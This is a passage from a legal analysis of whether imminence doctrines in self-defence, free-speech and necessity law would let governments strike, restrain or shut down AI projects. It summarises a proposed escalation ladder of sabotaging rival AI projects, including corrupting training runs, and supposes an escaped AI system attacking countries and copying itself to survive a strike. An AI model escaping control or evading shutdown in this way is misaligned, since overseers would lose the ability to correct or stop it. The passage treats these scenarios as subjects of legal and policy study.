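On the strict reading, a state may strike first only if it is virtually certain that an attack is coming, and knows when, where and from whom. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman gives a practical reason for this. A defender who waits until an attack is about to happen is more likely to have tried everything else and to have seen the enemy's real intentions. However, Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, has pointed out that virtually no use of force in history meets Webster's conditions.

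Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, would let a state act in the last window of opportunity in which it can still defend itself effectively, provided the attacker has both the intent and the capacity to attack. The timing therefore depends on when defence would stop being effective rather than on when the attack would come, but the enemy must still have decided to attack. Deeks gives the example of a state with concrete intelligence that another is about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists. The first state could bomb the storage site, but a general worry that a transfer might happen some day would not be enough.

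Daniel Bethlehem published his factors in 2012 as part of a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. Under them, a government need not know where an attack will happen or what form it will take, provided it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*, Suzanne Raine describes how governments stretched self-defence to cover a long campaign against terrorists, and how it then became available for long conflicts between states. She doubts that any threat can be perpetually imminent. A successful strike weakens the enemy, and with it the case for the next strike. It can also leave the attacker knowing less about what the enemy still has, a problem she sees in the debate over Iran's remaining capability.

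Thomas Oakley, a retired army lawyer on the staff at West Point, would drop imminence as a separate condition. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) he argues that Webster was writing about necessity, and that closeness in time is only one sign of it. He would require a state to show that:

- its adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack, or "measures tantamount" to one;
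- the alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable;
- competent intelligence indicates that an armed response is needed now.

The third condition can be met without any sign of a coming attack, if waiting would let the adversary reach "strategic immunity", the point where the harm from attacking it would be too great. Oakley says a state made this argument in a recent campaign. He does not name the state, but he was writing less than six weeks after the February strikes on Iran.

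A government that satisfied all three conditions and published its evidence, as Oakley says it should, would have a serious case. The weak point is his definition of an attack. He borrows from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein the idea that a state may intercept an attack to which its enemy has irrevocably committed itself. He then suggests that a state building an arsenal of existential destructive power, with the intent and capability to use it, has also begun to meet this condition. But a pilot who has taken off to bomb a city has committed himself to an attack, whereas a government enriching uranium has committed itself to having a weapon, which it may want only as a deterrent. If Oakley's first condition covers both cases, it does little to limit the other two conditions.

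### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Before Alexandr Wang warned about recursive self-improvement in November 2026, he had helped write a strategy in the spring of 2025 for how states could stop one another from attempting it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because everyone's survival would be at risk if the rival lost control of the system, and the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control. They expect other states to sabotage the project before it is finished, and argue that the expectation of sabotage should deter anyone from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

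Hendrycks and his co-authors set out a ladder of escalation. A state would start with espionage and move to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to agree on the ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, and open suspect projects to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers.

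Most of the ladder's lower rungs would not require a claim of self-defence. Deeks observes that cyber operations below the level of force may let states avoid that debate, though other rules against interfering in a foreign country would still apply. A missile strike would need a justification under Article 51, and a cyberattack that wrecked a power station probably would too. The Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, so if a strike on a data centre would be unlawful, a published ladder that ends in one is open to challenge even if no strike takes place.

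Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state trying to stop a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage through AI would have to attack before the rival's system was finished. If it could still deter the rival afterwards, the system would not have given a decisive advantage. So, on the assumptions that make attacking seem necessary, by the time the rival's own attack was imminent in the strict sense, it would be too late to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build such systems and verify that nobody does.

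How likely governments are to act on this is uncertain. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the overall probability of war low, but finds a preventive attack more likely from a state trying to keep its monopoly on advanced AI than from one trying to stop another state from gaining one. An attack to keep a monopoly would be harder to defend in law, because the state would be attacking a weaker rival for catching up.

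### The 2026 record under each reading

If a government feared a foreign AI company, it might ask its lawyers whether the 2026 record would justify bombing the company's data centres. On the strict reading the answer would be no, because nothing in the record shows who would attack, whom they would attack, or when.

The last-window reading makes more use of the record, which documents speed better than anything else. Suppose the government knew that a dangerous system was two years away at the old pace. If progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, as METR estimated, the government could expect the system in about twelve months, or in eight or eighteen at the ends of METR's range. But it cannot know the two-year figure, because researchers have not agreed on the capability at which the danger begins, so it could not say even which year the window closes. It would also lack evidence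 that anyone intended to attack.

Bethlehem's factors conflict. The possible damage is enormous, and his principles allow a state to act without knowing what form an attack will take, which people warning about superintelligence cannot specify. But informed people dispute the probability, the company's government has no pattern of earlier attacks, and milder options remain, such as negotiation or controls on chip exports. To justify a strike, a government would have to let the scale of the harm outweigh nearly everything else. Since Bethlehem gives the factors no weights, nobody could prove that it was wrong to do so.

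Oakley's test comes closest to permitting a strike. The government could argue that once the feedback loop in AI research sustains itself, the leader will pull away and become immune to attack. In September, though, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak for that. Even a government that distrusted that estimate would struggle to meet the requirement for competent intelligence. Most of the key evidence is secret. A foreign intelligence service might steal it, but the METR researchers who had seen it were still very uncertain. It would also be hard to rule out alternatives, such as inspections, that no one had tried.

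### Whether building AI can be an armed attack

All these readings require an armed attack, even if only a future one. Oakley's broad category includes campaigns by proxy forces, aggression at sea and cyberattacks with physical effects. Training a model on one's own territory resembles none of these. It is more like running a weapons laboratory that also makes medicines and accounting software. If building a reactor at Osirak was not yet a tangible threat to use force, it is hard to see how a data centre could be one, since a reactor at least has a known path to a bomb.

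A lawyer defending an attack could cite some evidence of intent. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They also cite a 2024 report in which a United States congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. They think China and Russia could rationally see such a project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents, and therefore to their existence. That explains why the two countries might attack, but it would not make the attack lawful. States routinely seek military superiority, and Article 51 does not give their rivals a right to attack them for it. The British jurist Christopher Greenwood, who accepts a flexible idea of imminence, still asks for evidence that the other side has the weapons and intends to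 use them.

The case is weaker still if the fear is that the developers will lose control, because nobody in that scenario intends an attack. The company would be as much a victim as anyone else, and its government might be trying to prevent the disaster. Deeks defines anticipatory self-defence as force against an attack by a state or a non-state actor, and lawyers have so far used "non-state actor" for terrorist groups and other organised groups of people. An AI system acting on its own might one day count as one, but a system that nobody has yet built cannot be planning an attack.

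Webster's original dispute is more useful here than the modern doctrine that grew out of it. The Caroline belonged to private citizens, and the United States had tried and failed to stop them from helping the rebels. If an escaped AI system were attacking other countries from American data centres and Washington could not shut it down, a foreign government would be in much the same position as MacNab, and Webster's conditions would apply almost as he wrote them. Under those conditions, the government would have to wait until the harm was under way or very close. By then, bombing a data centre might achieve nothing, because the system could have copied itself elsewhere. A state that wanted to act before such an accident would have to rely on other law, such as the state of necessity.

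### What a looser test would allow

Suppose states accepted that a fast-moving programme can justify force before any attack is in sight. Under a last-window test that did not require intent, the window would nearly always be closing. When capability doubles every few months, each month of delay leaves the rival stronger and a strike less likely to work. The same would hold for missile defence, biotechnology or any other field where one country was improving quickly. If the United States and China were racing each other, each could claim that this year was its last chance to stop the other.

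A strike made on that basis would give the target a much better claim, because the attacker would be relying on a forecast while the target could point to an armed attack that had already occurred, as Iran did in June. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect clear threats to prevent such strikes. Their comparison with nuclear deterrence is not exact, however, because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while rival governments could disagree about whether an AI project is "destabilising".

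Even a government acting in good faith would have trouble producing evidence. After al Kibar, the CIA could show pictures of a building that looked like a reactor. A data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one that answers customers' questions, so the attacker would have to prove its case with stolen files and expert opinion. Successful sabotage could also make the next case harder to prove, since the developer would then have good reason to hide its work. The inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors want would help, but they depend on the owner's consent.

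International law allows the Security Council to authorise force against any "threat to the peace", even one that is not imminent. The 2004 panel wanted arguments for preventive military action to be put to the Council, with good evidence to support them. The Council could consider a trend without asking when the harm would occur. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, including the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be running the project in question.

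## Brandenburg v. Ohio and limits on speech that may lead to harm

A government that fears an AI project on its own territory has less violent options than a missile strike. It could forbid a company to release a model, or order a scientist not to publish a method for training more capable ones. In the United States, such an order may violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American judges have argued for a century about how close a harm must be before the government may restrict speech that could cause it. For speech that urges others to break the law, they settled on a strict imminence test.

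### The Klan rally and the three elements

The imminence test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. Film of the rally showed twelve hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

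The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". Lawyers usually divide this into three elements, all of which a prosecutor must prove: the speaker intended to cause lawless action, the action was imminent, and it was likely to happen. Ohio's law failed because it punished mere advocacy along with incitement, and the trial judge had not told the jury to separate the two. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether Brandenburg's own speech met the test.

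### From Schenck to Dennis

Fifty years earlier the Court had given speakers much less protection. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919) it upheld the conviction of a man whose leaflets denounced conscription during the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress could prevent, and he called this "a question of proximity and degree". The danger was slight, since the most inciting sentence in the leaflet told readers to do their share to uphold the people's rights.

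Holmes and Justice Louis Brandeis soon began to dissent from similar convictions. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court upheld a conviction for publishing a revolutionary manifesto. Holmes wrote in dissent that an attempt to start an uprising at once would have raised a different question from a call for one "at some indefinite time in the future".

Brandeis gave the reason for this distinction in *Whitney v. California* (1927). The Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to organise a communist party. Brandeis agreed with the result because she had not argued at trial that there was no clear and present danger, but he rejected the majority's reasoning. He argued that when other people have time to answer a speaker, the government should let them, and that it may step in only when a serious harm would arrive before the public could discuss it. For Brandeis, imminence depended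 on how long public debate needs to work, which makes it a kind of lead time.

The Cold War tested this view. In 1948 the federal government indicted twelve leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to teach and advocate the government's violent overthrow, and eleven of them stood trial together. They had not attempted a revolution or set a date for one, but the jury found that they intended to act "as speedily as circumstances would permit".

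On appeal, Judge Learned Hand upheld the convictions in *United States v. Dennis* (Hand, 1950). He wrote that courts must decide "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. He said he had deliberately written "improbability" where others would have written "remoteness". If two harms are equally probable, he thought it irrational to prevent the immediate one and tolerate the later one, unless we do not care about the people who come after us. Distance in time mattered to him only for practical reasons, because something may happen in the interval to stop the harm and because "the reliability of a guess decreases with the length of the future". When he applied the formula, he explained "how imminent" as "how probable of execution", which puts him among the lawyers who read imminence as likelihood.

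Hand found the danger probable enough because in 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin and western Europe had strong communist parties, and he thought any border incident might start a war.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the convictions, and an opinion by Chief Justice Fred Vinson for four justices adopted Hand's formula. Vinson wrote that the government did not have to wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". He compared the conspiracy to a chemical reaction and argued that once the ingredients are present, the government need not wait for the catalyst. People who warn about recursive self-improvement reason similarly. But Vinson could rely on a jury's finding that the defendants intended violence, and nobody has made such a finding about AI developers.

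Vinson also went further than Hand by refusing to make the revolution's chance of success the criterion, since even a doomed revolt would do great damage. The political scientist Joseph Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, places Vinson's version somewhere between the clear and present danger test and the older "bad tendency" test, under which the government could punish words that merely tended to cause harm.

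### Hand's formula and very large harms

Suppose a scientist wants to publish a new method for training AI models, and a government expert testifies that publication has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that the judge values free speech highly and will suppress a publication only if doing so saves at least 100 lives on average. The expected deaths from publishing the scientist's paper are eighty times that threshold.

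Now suppose a man with a megaphone is urging an angry crowd to burn down an occupied building. The crowd has an even chance of doing it, and if it does, twenty people will die. That is ten expected deaths, well below the judge's limit. Based on expected deaths alone, the judge would silence the scientist but let the man continue.

In general, the judge suppresses the speech if p × G is greater than B, where p is the probability of the harm, G is its size and B is the value of leaving the speech alone. With these numbers, the scientist wins only if p is below 100 divided by eight billion, or one in eighty million. No expert could tell a court whether the chance of extinction from one paper is one in ten million or one in a billion. The scientist would lose because nobody can prove that p is low enough.

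Hand would have applied the formula somewhat differently. He said that courts must weigh the interests "qualitatively", and he thought that a man who tells a mob that is ready to riot to begin has no protection. His formula also covers only restrictions that are necessary to avoid the danger, so the government's case would be weaker if another laboratory were about to publish the same method. But for a harm as large as extinction, the formula still favours suppression unless a judge refuses to act on very small probabilities.

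It can also produce opposite answers from equally good guesses. Suppose publishing the paper would let outside researchers find a flaw in the method, and that this had a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Publication would then save, on average, 8,000 more lives than it took. The result would depend on which expert's estimate of a tiny probability the judge believed.

The size of the harm plays no part in the *Brandenburg* test, so the government cannot make up for a distant or unlikely harm by describing a worse one. Brandeis had treated seriousness as an extra condition that the government must meet, whereas Hand let it make up for low probability. Justice William O. Douglas, who joined the *Brandenburg* decision, wrote that the threats in the earlier cases were "often loud but always puny" and that nervous judges had treated them as serious.

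A drawback of *Brandenburg* is that it would protect a speaker who had a one-in-ten chance of setting off a global catastrophe in five years' time. The justices in 1969 were thinking about Klansmen and communists, whose speeches other people could answer before anything happened. The argument that people can answer dangerous speech is weaker when public debate cannot stop the harm.

In *Brandenburg* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court did not overrule *Dennis*. It said both cases rested on the same principle, which is hard to reconcile with Vinson's opinion in *Dennis*. A government lawyer could therefore still cite Hand's formula in a case about AI, but judges have little reason to prefer it to the *Brandenburg* test in advocacy cases.

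### Hess and the word "later"

Four years after *Brandenburg*, the U.S. Supreme Court showed in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) how imminent the lawless action must be. Antiwar demonstrators had blocked a street at Indiana University, and a sheriff and his deputies were clearing it. Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct.

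The Court reversed his conviction, saying that Hess was at best counselling moderation and at worst advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time". Justice William Rehnquist, joined by two others, dissented. He thought the words could have meant more or less immediate action against the police, and that the trial court was entitled to read them that way. Both sides were arguing over whether the crowd might return within a short time, and a harm that may come in 2028 or 2035 is much further away than that.

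In the AI debate, this rule most clearly protects the people who give warnings. An activist who tells a crowd that people will one day have to tear down the data centres is in roughly Hess's position, and the state could not punish him for saying so. He would lose that protection if he urged an angry crowd at the gates to break in now. A prosecutor can charge a protester who chains an office door, as Wynd Kaufmyn did at OpenAI, for the act itself, without relying on her words.

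### When the words are information

*Brandenburg* concerns people who urge others to break the law. A scientist who publishes a training method, or a company that releases a model, usually urges nobody to do anything. If the test applied to them, they would nearly always win, because the government could not show that they intended a crime.

At least one federal appeals court has refused to extend the test that far. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from the lawsuit, even though the murders came long after publication. A publisher that was only careless would be in a much stronger position.

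Chatbots fit the test badly for a different reason. If a model encourages a user to commit a crime, a court would have to ask who intended the crime, and the developer may not have known about the conversation. Courts have hardly begun to deal with this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and the judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) explains in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the parties settled before the court gave a final answer, and thinks that many chatbot outputs are protected. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the advocacy group TechFreedom, criticizes the judge's reasoning as contrary to law and logic.

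More rulings are likely, since the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. If courts treat AI outputs as speech, a law aimed at a chatbot's message would face strict scrutiny. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that the government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The imminence of a harm would matter as evidence, but strict scrutiny does not separately require it.

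### Orders not to publish

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government has stopped.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in a short unsigned opinion, that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. William Brennan wanted proof that it would inevitably,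 directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

Stewart's and Brennan's versions both require the harm from publication to be close and almost certain. Unlike Hand's formula, they don't let a court accept less certainty when the harm would be worse.

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin nevertheless issued such an order. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which allows courts to stop people from disclosing restricted data on nuclear weapons.

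In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a great deal of money, industry and expertise to build the bomb. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from dead ends, and he issued a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a worse outcome than wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom to publish. He found that the case met Stewart's standard and distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers case, which concerned historical material.

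Warren read "immediate" broadly. The article's direct effect would have been to shorten a foreign weapons programme, and any explosion might have been many years away. His comparison of the two possible mistakes is much closer to Hand's formula than to *Brandenburg*. The ruling is also a weak precedent because no higher court reviewed the injunction. The government dropped the case in September 1979 after another newspaper printed a letter with similar information.

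### Whether weights and code are speech

The rule against prior restraints protects research papers, but a model's weights are less obviously speech. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, the government cannot recall the copies. The harm from a dangerous release is therefore irreparable, and punishing the developer later is a poor substitute for stopping the release.

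The arguments about weights grew out of older disputes over computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

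In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court applied a less demanding test than *Brandenburg*'s. A website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did when someone ran it. Judges review such rules under intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably narrow rule.

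In February 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey ruled on a state law that made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company behind the files lost because its complaint did not give enough facts about how people used the code to express anything. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the ruling also helps technology companies, because the court confirmed that the First Amendment can cover code.

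Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code that shows additional signs of expression. It claims that the appeals courts are now split. The company filed its petition on 10 August (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

The functional approach would leave model weights with little protection. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that releasing weights is conduct because weights are machine-readable parameters that people do not use to communicate with one another. They think a model can produce protected speech even if its weights are not speech. Lawfare reported, however, that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First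 Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. The comment relied on cases that treat source code as speech.

Trevino and Nikolich are more persuasive about most commercial releases, because nobody reads a file of several hundred billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. But Krause's wording leaves room for exceptions. Researchers who publish weights so that others can check a finding or study how the model represents ideas could plead specific facts showing an expressive use. A court might then treat their release much as the *Corley* court treated the DVD program, as speech that the government can regulate for what it does.

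### Holder and preventive judgements

Since 2010 the government has had a precedent much more favourable to prevention. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, activists wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law makes it a crime to give designated foreign terrorist organisations material support, which includes training and expert advice.

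The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three, even as applied to peaceful lessons. It reasoned that such help could free an organisation's resources for violence or make the organisation look more legitimate. The government did not have to show that any particular lesson would lead to an attack, because the law was meant to prevent harm before it took shape. The majority gave weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive on national security, where evidence is often incomplete, and did not apply *Brandenburg*. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have limited convictions for this kind of speech to people who knew or intended that it would assist terrorism.

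The law in *Holder* covered only support that people gave to designated groups or coordinated with them. The activists could still praise the PKK in public and publish whatever they liked about it. A similar law might stop an American engineer from advising a named foreign AI laboratory, but *Holder* gives much less support to an order that stops her from publicly posting a paper.

### The 2026 record under each standard

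Suppose the government asked a court to stop a laboratory from publishing a training method that would let its rivals' models catch up by one doubling of the time horizon. Publication would save the rivals about four months, based on METR's later estimate of 129 days per doubling since 2023. The government would offer the 2026 record as evidence that those months matter.

The record would not help the government under *Brandenburg*, because the scientists are not urging anyone to commit a crime, and fast progress in software tasks does not show that lawless action is about to occur. The same evidence might be enough under Hand's formula, since senior people in the industry fear a loss of control and the harm would be enormous. But the record contains no estimate of how much one paper would add to that risk, so the judge would have to supply one. Hand's warning that guesses about the future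 become less reliable the further ahead they are would count against the government, especially since forecasters disagree widely about superintelligence.

The Pentagon Papers standard would be even harder to meet. Losing control of AI would certainly be irreparable, but the harm would not follow directly from publication, because other companies would first have to adopt the method, use it to train more capable models and then lose control of them. The government also could not say when this would happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself, which makes it very difficult to call the outcome inevitable.

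The government's best precedent would be the *Progressive* case, because Warren accepted a shorter path to a dangerous technology as the harm. The government could compare saving four months on the way to superintelligence to saving a few years on the way to a hydrogen bomb. But AI has no agreed danger point, so the government could not show what the rivals would reach four months sooner, whereas everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb does and several countries had tested one. The government would also need a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. Much of its strongest evidence would be secret, though a judge could read the originals in private.

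*Holder* would help the government if Congress had passed a law against assisting particular foreign AI projects and had explained why it feared them. The Court did not require proof that each act of support would cause harm, and Congress could draw on a record of accelerating AI progress in making that kind of preventive judgement. But the PKK had a history of killing people, so a laboratory that has only trained models would be a weaker case for deference.

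The record of AI trends would be most useful in a dispute about model weights if a court treated their release as conduct, or as speech that the government regulates for its function. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not show that harm is imminent. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, largely because Congress had reasonably predicted that many stations would otherwise decline. The justices deferred to that prediction because substantial evidence supported it. A trend can therefore justify some burdens on speech. For an order against one set of weights, however, the government would need tests of that model, such as how well it breaks into computers, because a general trend does not show that a particular release is dangerous.

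### Rules that do not restrict speech

Many proposed AI rules would not raise these questions. Some would limit the computing power used to train a model, while others would require companies to test systems before connecting them to the internet or to protect model weights from theft. These rules restrict industrial activity, and *Brandenburg* is irrelevant to them because they don't punish anyone for advocating anything. Whether a shutdown order restricts speech depends partly on whether model outputs count as speech.

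A developer could still object that a training limit stops it from creating expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, so the government cannot always avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials used to produce speech. But that tax singled out the press. A limit on computing power that applied equally to models for chemistry, software and conversation would be much easier to defend, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

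Reporting duties involve speech because the government is making a company say something. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used this argument to challenge California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. xAI has appealed.

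The result may depend on which test the appeals court chooses, according to Lawfare. Under the lenient *Zauderer* standard, the government can generally require a business to disclose plain facts if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest. Under *Central Hudson*, the government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Neither standard requires imminent harm, so a state could defend a duty to report accelerating progress without proving that the acceleration will end in disaster.

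The details of a rule can still make the stricter cases apply. A security law could require a company to protect its model weights without restricting anyone's speech. If the same law also forbade employees to tell the public about a dangerous flaw in a model, it would be a prior restraint on the people best placed to warn of it.

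## The Danube dam case, climate rulings and harm that is distant but certain

A government could break international law over AI without using force or restricting speech. Suppose a country has promised in an investment treaty to let a foreign company run a data centre there. If the government shuts the data centre because it fears what the company is training, it breaks the treaty, and its lawyers would probably plead a state of necessity.

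In the leading case on the plea of necessity, which concerned dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a peril can be imminent even if it is far in the future, provided that it is certain. Courts in climate cases have since ordered governments to act against harm that may take decades to arrive. These rulings give people who warn about AI their best chance of persuading a court without giving a date for the harm.

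### The treaty and Hungary's change of mind

On 16 September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations between Bratislava and Budapest. According to the International Court of Justice (1997) in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, the larger power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, was designed to run mainly when demand for electricity peaked. A reservoir of sixty square kilometres would hold back the river and release water through the turbines twice a day. A smaller dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the resulting swings in the water level.

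By 1989 the project had many critics in Hungary. In February the government agreed to finish the works fifteen months ahead of schedule, but in May it suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam there. The dam at Gabčíkovo was already 85% complete.

Hungary said that the project would lower the groundwater in the Szigetköz, a plain beside the river, and wipe out much of its plant and animal life. It also feared that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and reduce the yield of wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Hungary called this a "state of ecological necessity". Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted the Danube on its own territory in October 1992. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and in 1993 Hungary and Slovakia took it to the Court.

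### The conditions for pleading necessity

The conditions now stand in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts at the United Nations, completed in 2001. The Court applied an earlier draft with very similar wording and held that its conditions reflected customary law. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if:

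- breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation itself does not rule out the plea;
- the state has not contributed to the situation.

The state must meet all of these conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has. Even a successful plea leaves the treaty in force, and Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression. The plea might therefore help a government that closed a foreign company's data centre on its own territory, but not one that bombed a data centre abroad.

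One example in the Commission's commentary on Article 25 is the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested. Another is Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in part of the high seas, imposed because the season was about to open and Russia feared that hunters would exterminate the seals. The commentary also treats the Caroline raid as really a case of necessity. In all three cases the harm had begun or was about to begin.

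### "Certain and inevitable"

The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but it was much stricter about whether that interest was in peril. Hungary had spoken in 1989 of "uncertainties" and had asked for new studies, but the Court held that uncertainty alone, however serious, could not establish that a peril existed. It said that imminence is a synonym for "immediacy" or "proximity" and means much more than possibility.

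But the court added that a long-term peril might count as imminent once a state has established that its realization, "however far off it might be, is not thereby any less certain and inevitable". Certainty can therefore substitute for closeness in time. The imaginary dam described earlier that will definitely collapse in thirty years would qualify, but the one with an even chance of collapsing would not, even though its only remedy has to start this month.

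The sensible reading of "inevitable" is that the harm will happen if the state keeps to the treaty. Hungary would therefore have had to show that building and running the dams as agreed was bound to ruin the river or the water supply. The word cannot mean that the harm will happen whatever anyone does, because then breaking the treaty would achieve nothing.

The qualification is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that the breach be the only way to avert the harm. If a harm is certain but decades off, the state usually has time to renegotiate or find a milder remedy. The plea is most likely to succeed when a state must act now to stop a harm that will come much later, for example by keeping a poison out of groundwater that nobody could clean afterwards.

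### Why Hungary lost

The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros were uncertain because the two countries had not settled how they would run the power stations. Erosion below the dam was a more serious worry, but dredging for building materials had already deepened that stretch before 1980, so the project was not the only cause. Hungary could also have added gravel to the river or purified river water for Budapest. The International Court of Justice held that the higher cost of these remedies made no difference.

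In the Gabčíkovo case, Hungary's own scientists weakened its argument. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the works were finished. The Academy had also advised that nobody could be certain the harm would happen. This advice justified more research, but it ruled out a claim that the harm was inevitable.

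The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway because it had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, then asked for the work to go faster, and stopped it three months after that request. The Court also held that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by putting its diversion into operation.

Both sides had filed a great deal of scientific evidence, and the Court said it did not need to decide whose was better. Judge Géza Herczegh, a Hungarian, objected in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (Herczegh, 1997). He accepted that the judges could not settle questions of biology or hydrology, but thought they should have ruled on the legal consequences of facts that one side alleged and the other admitted or did not address. If a government pleads necessity over AI and the experts disagree, judges who follow the majority's approach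 may simply conclude that the government has not proved its case.

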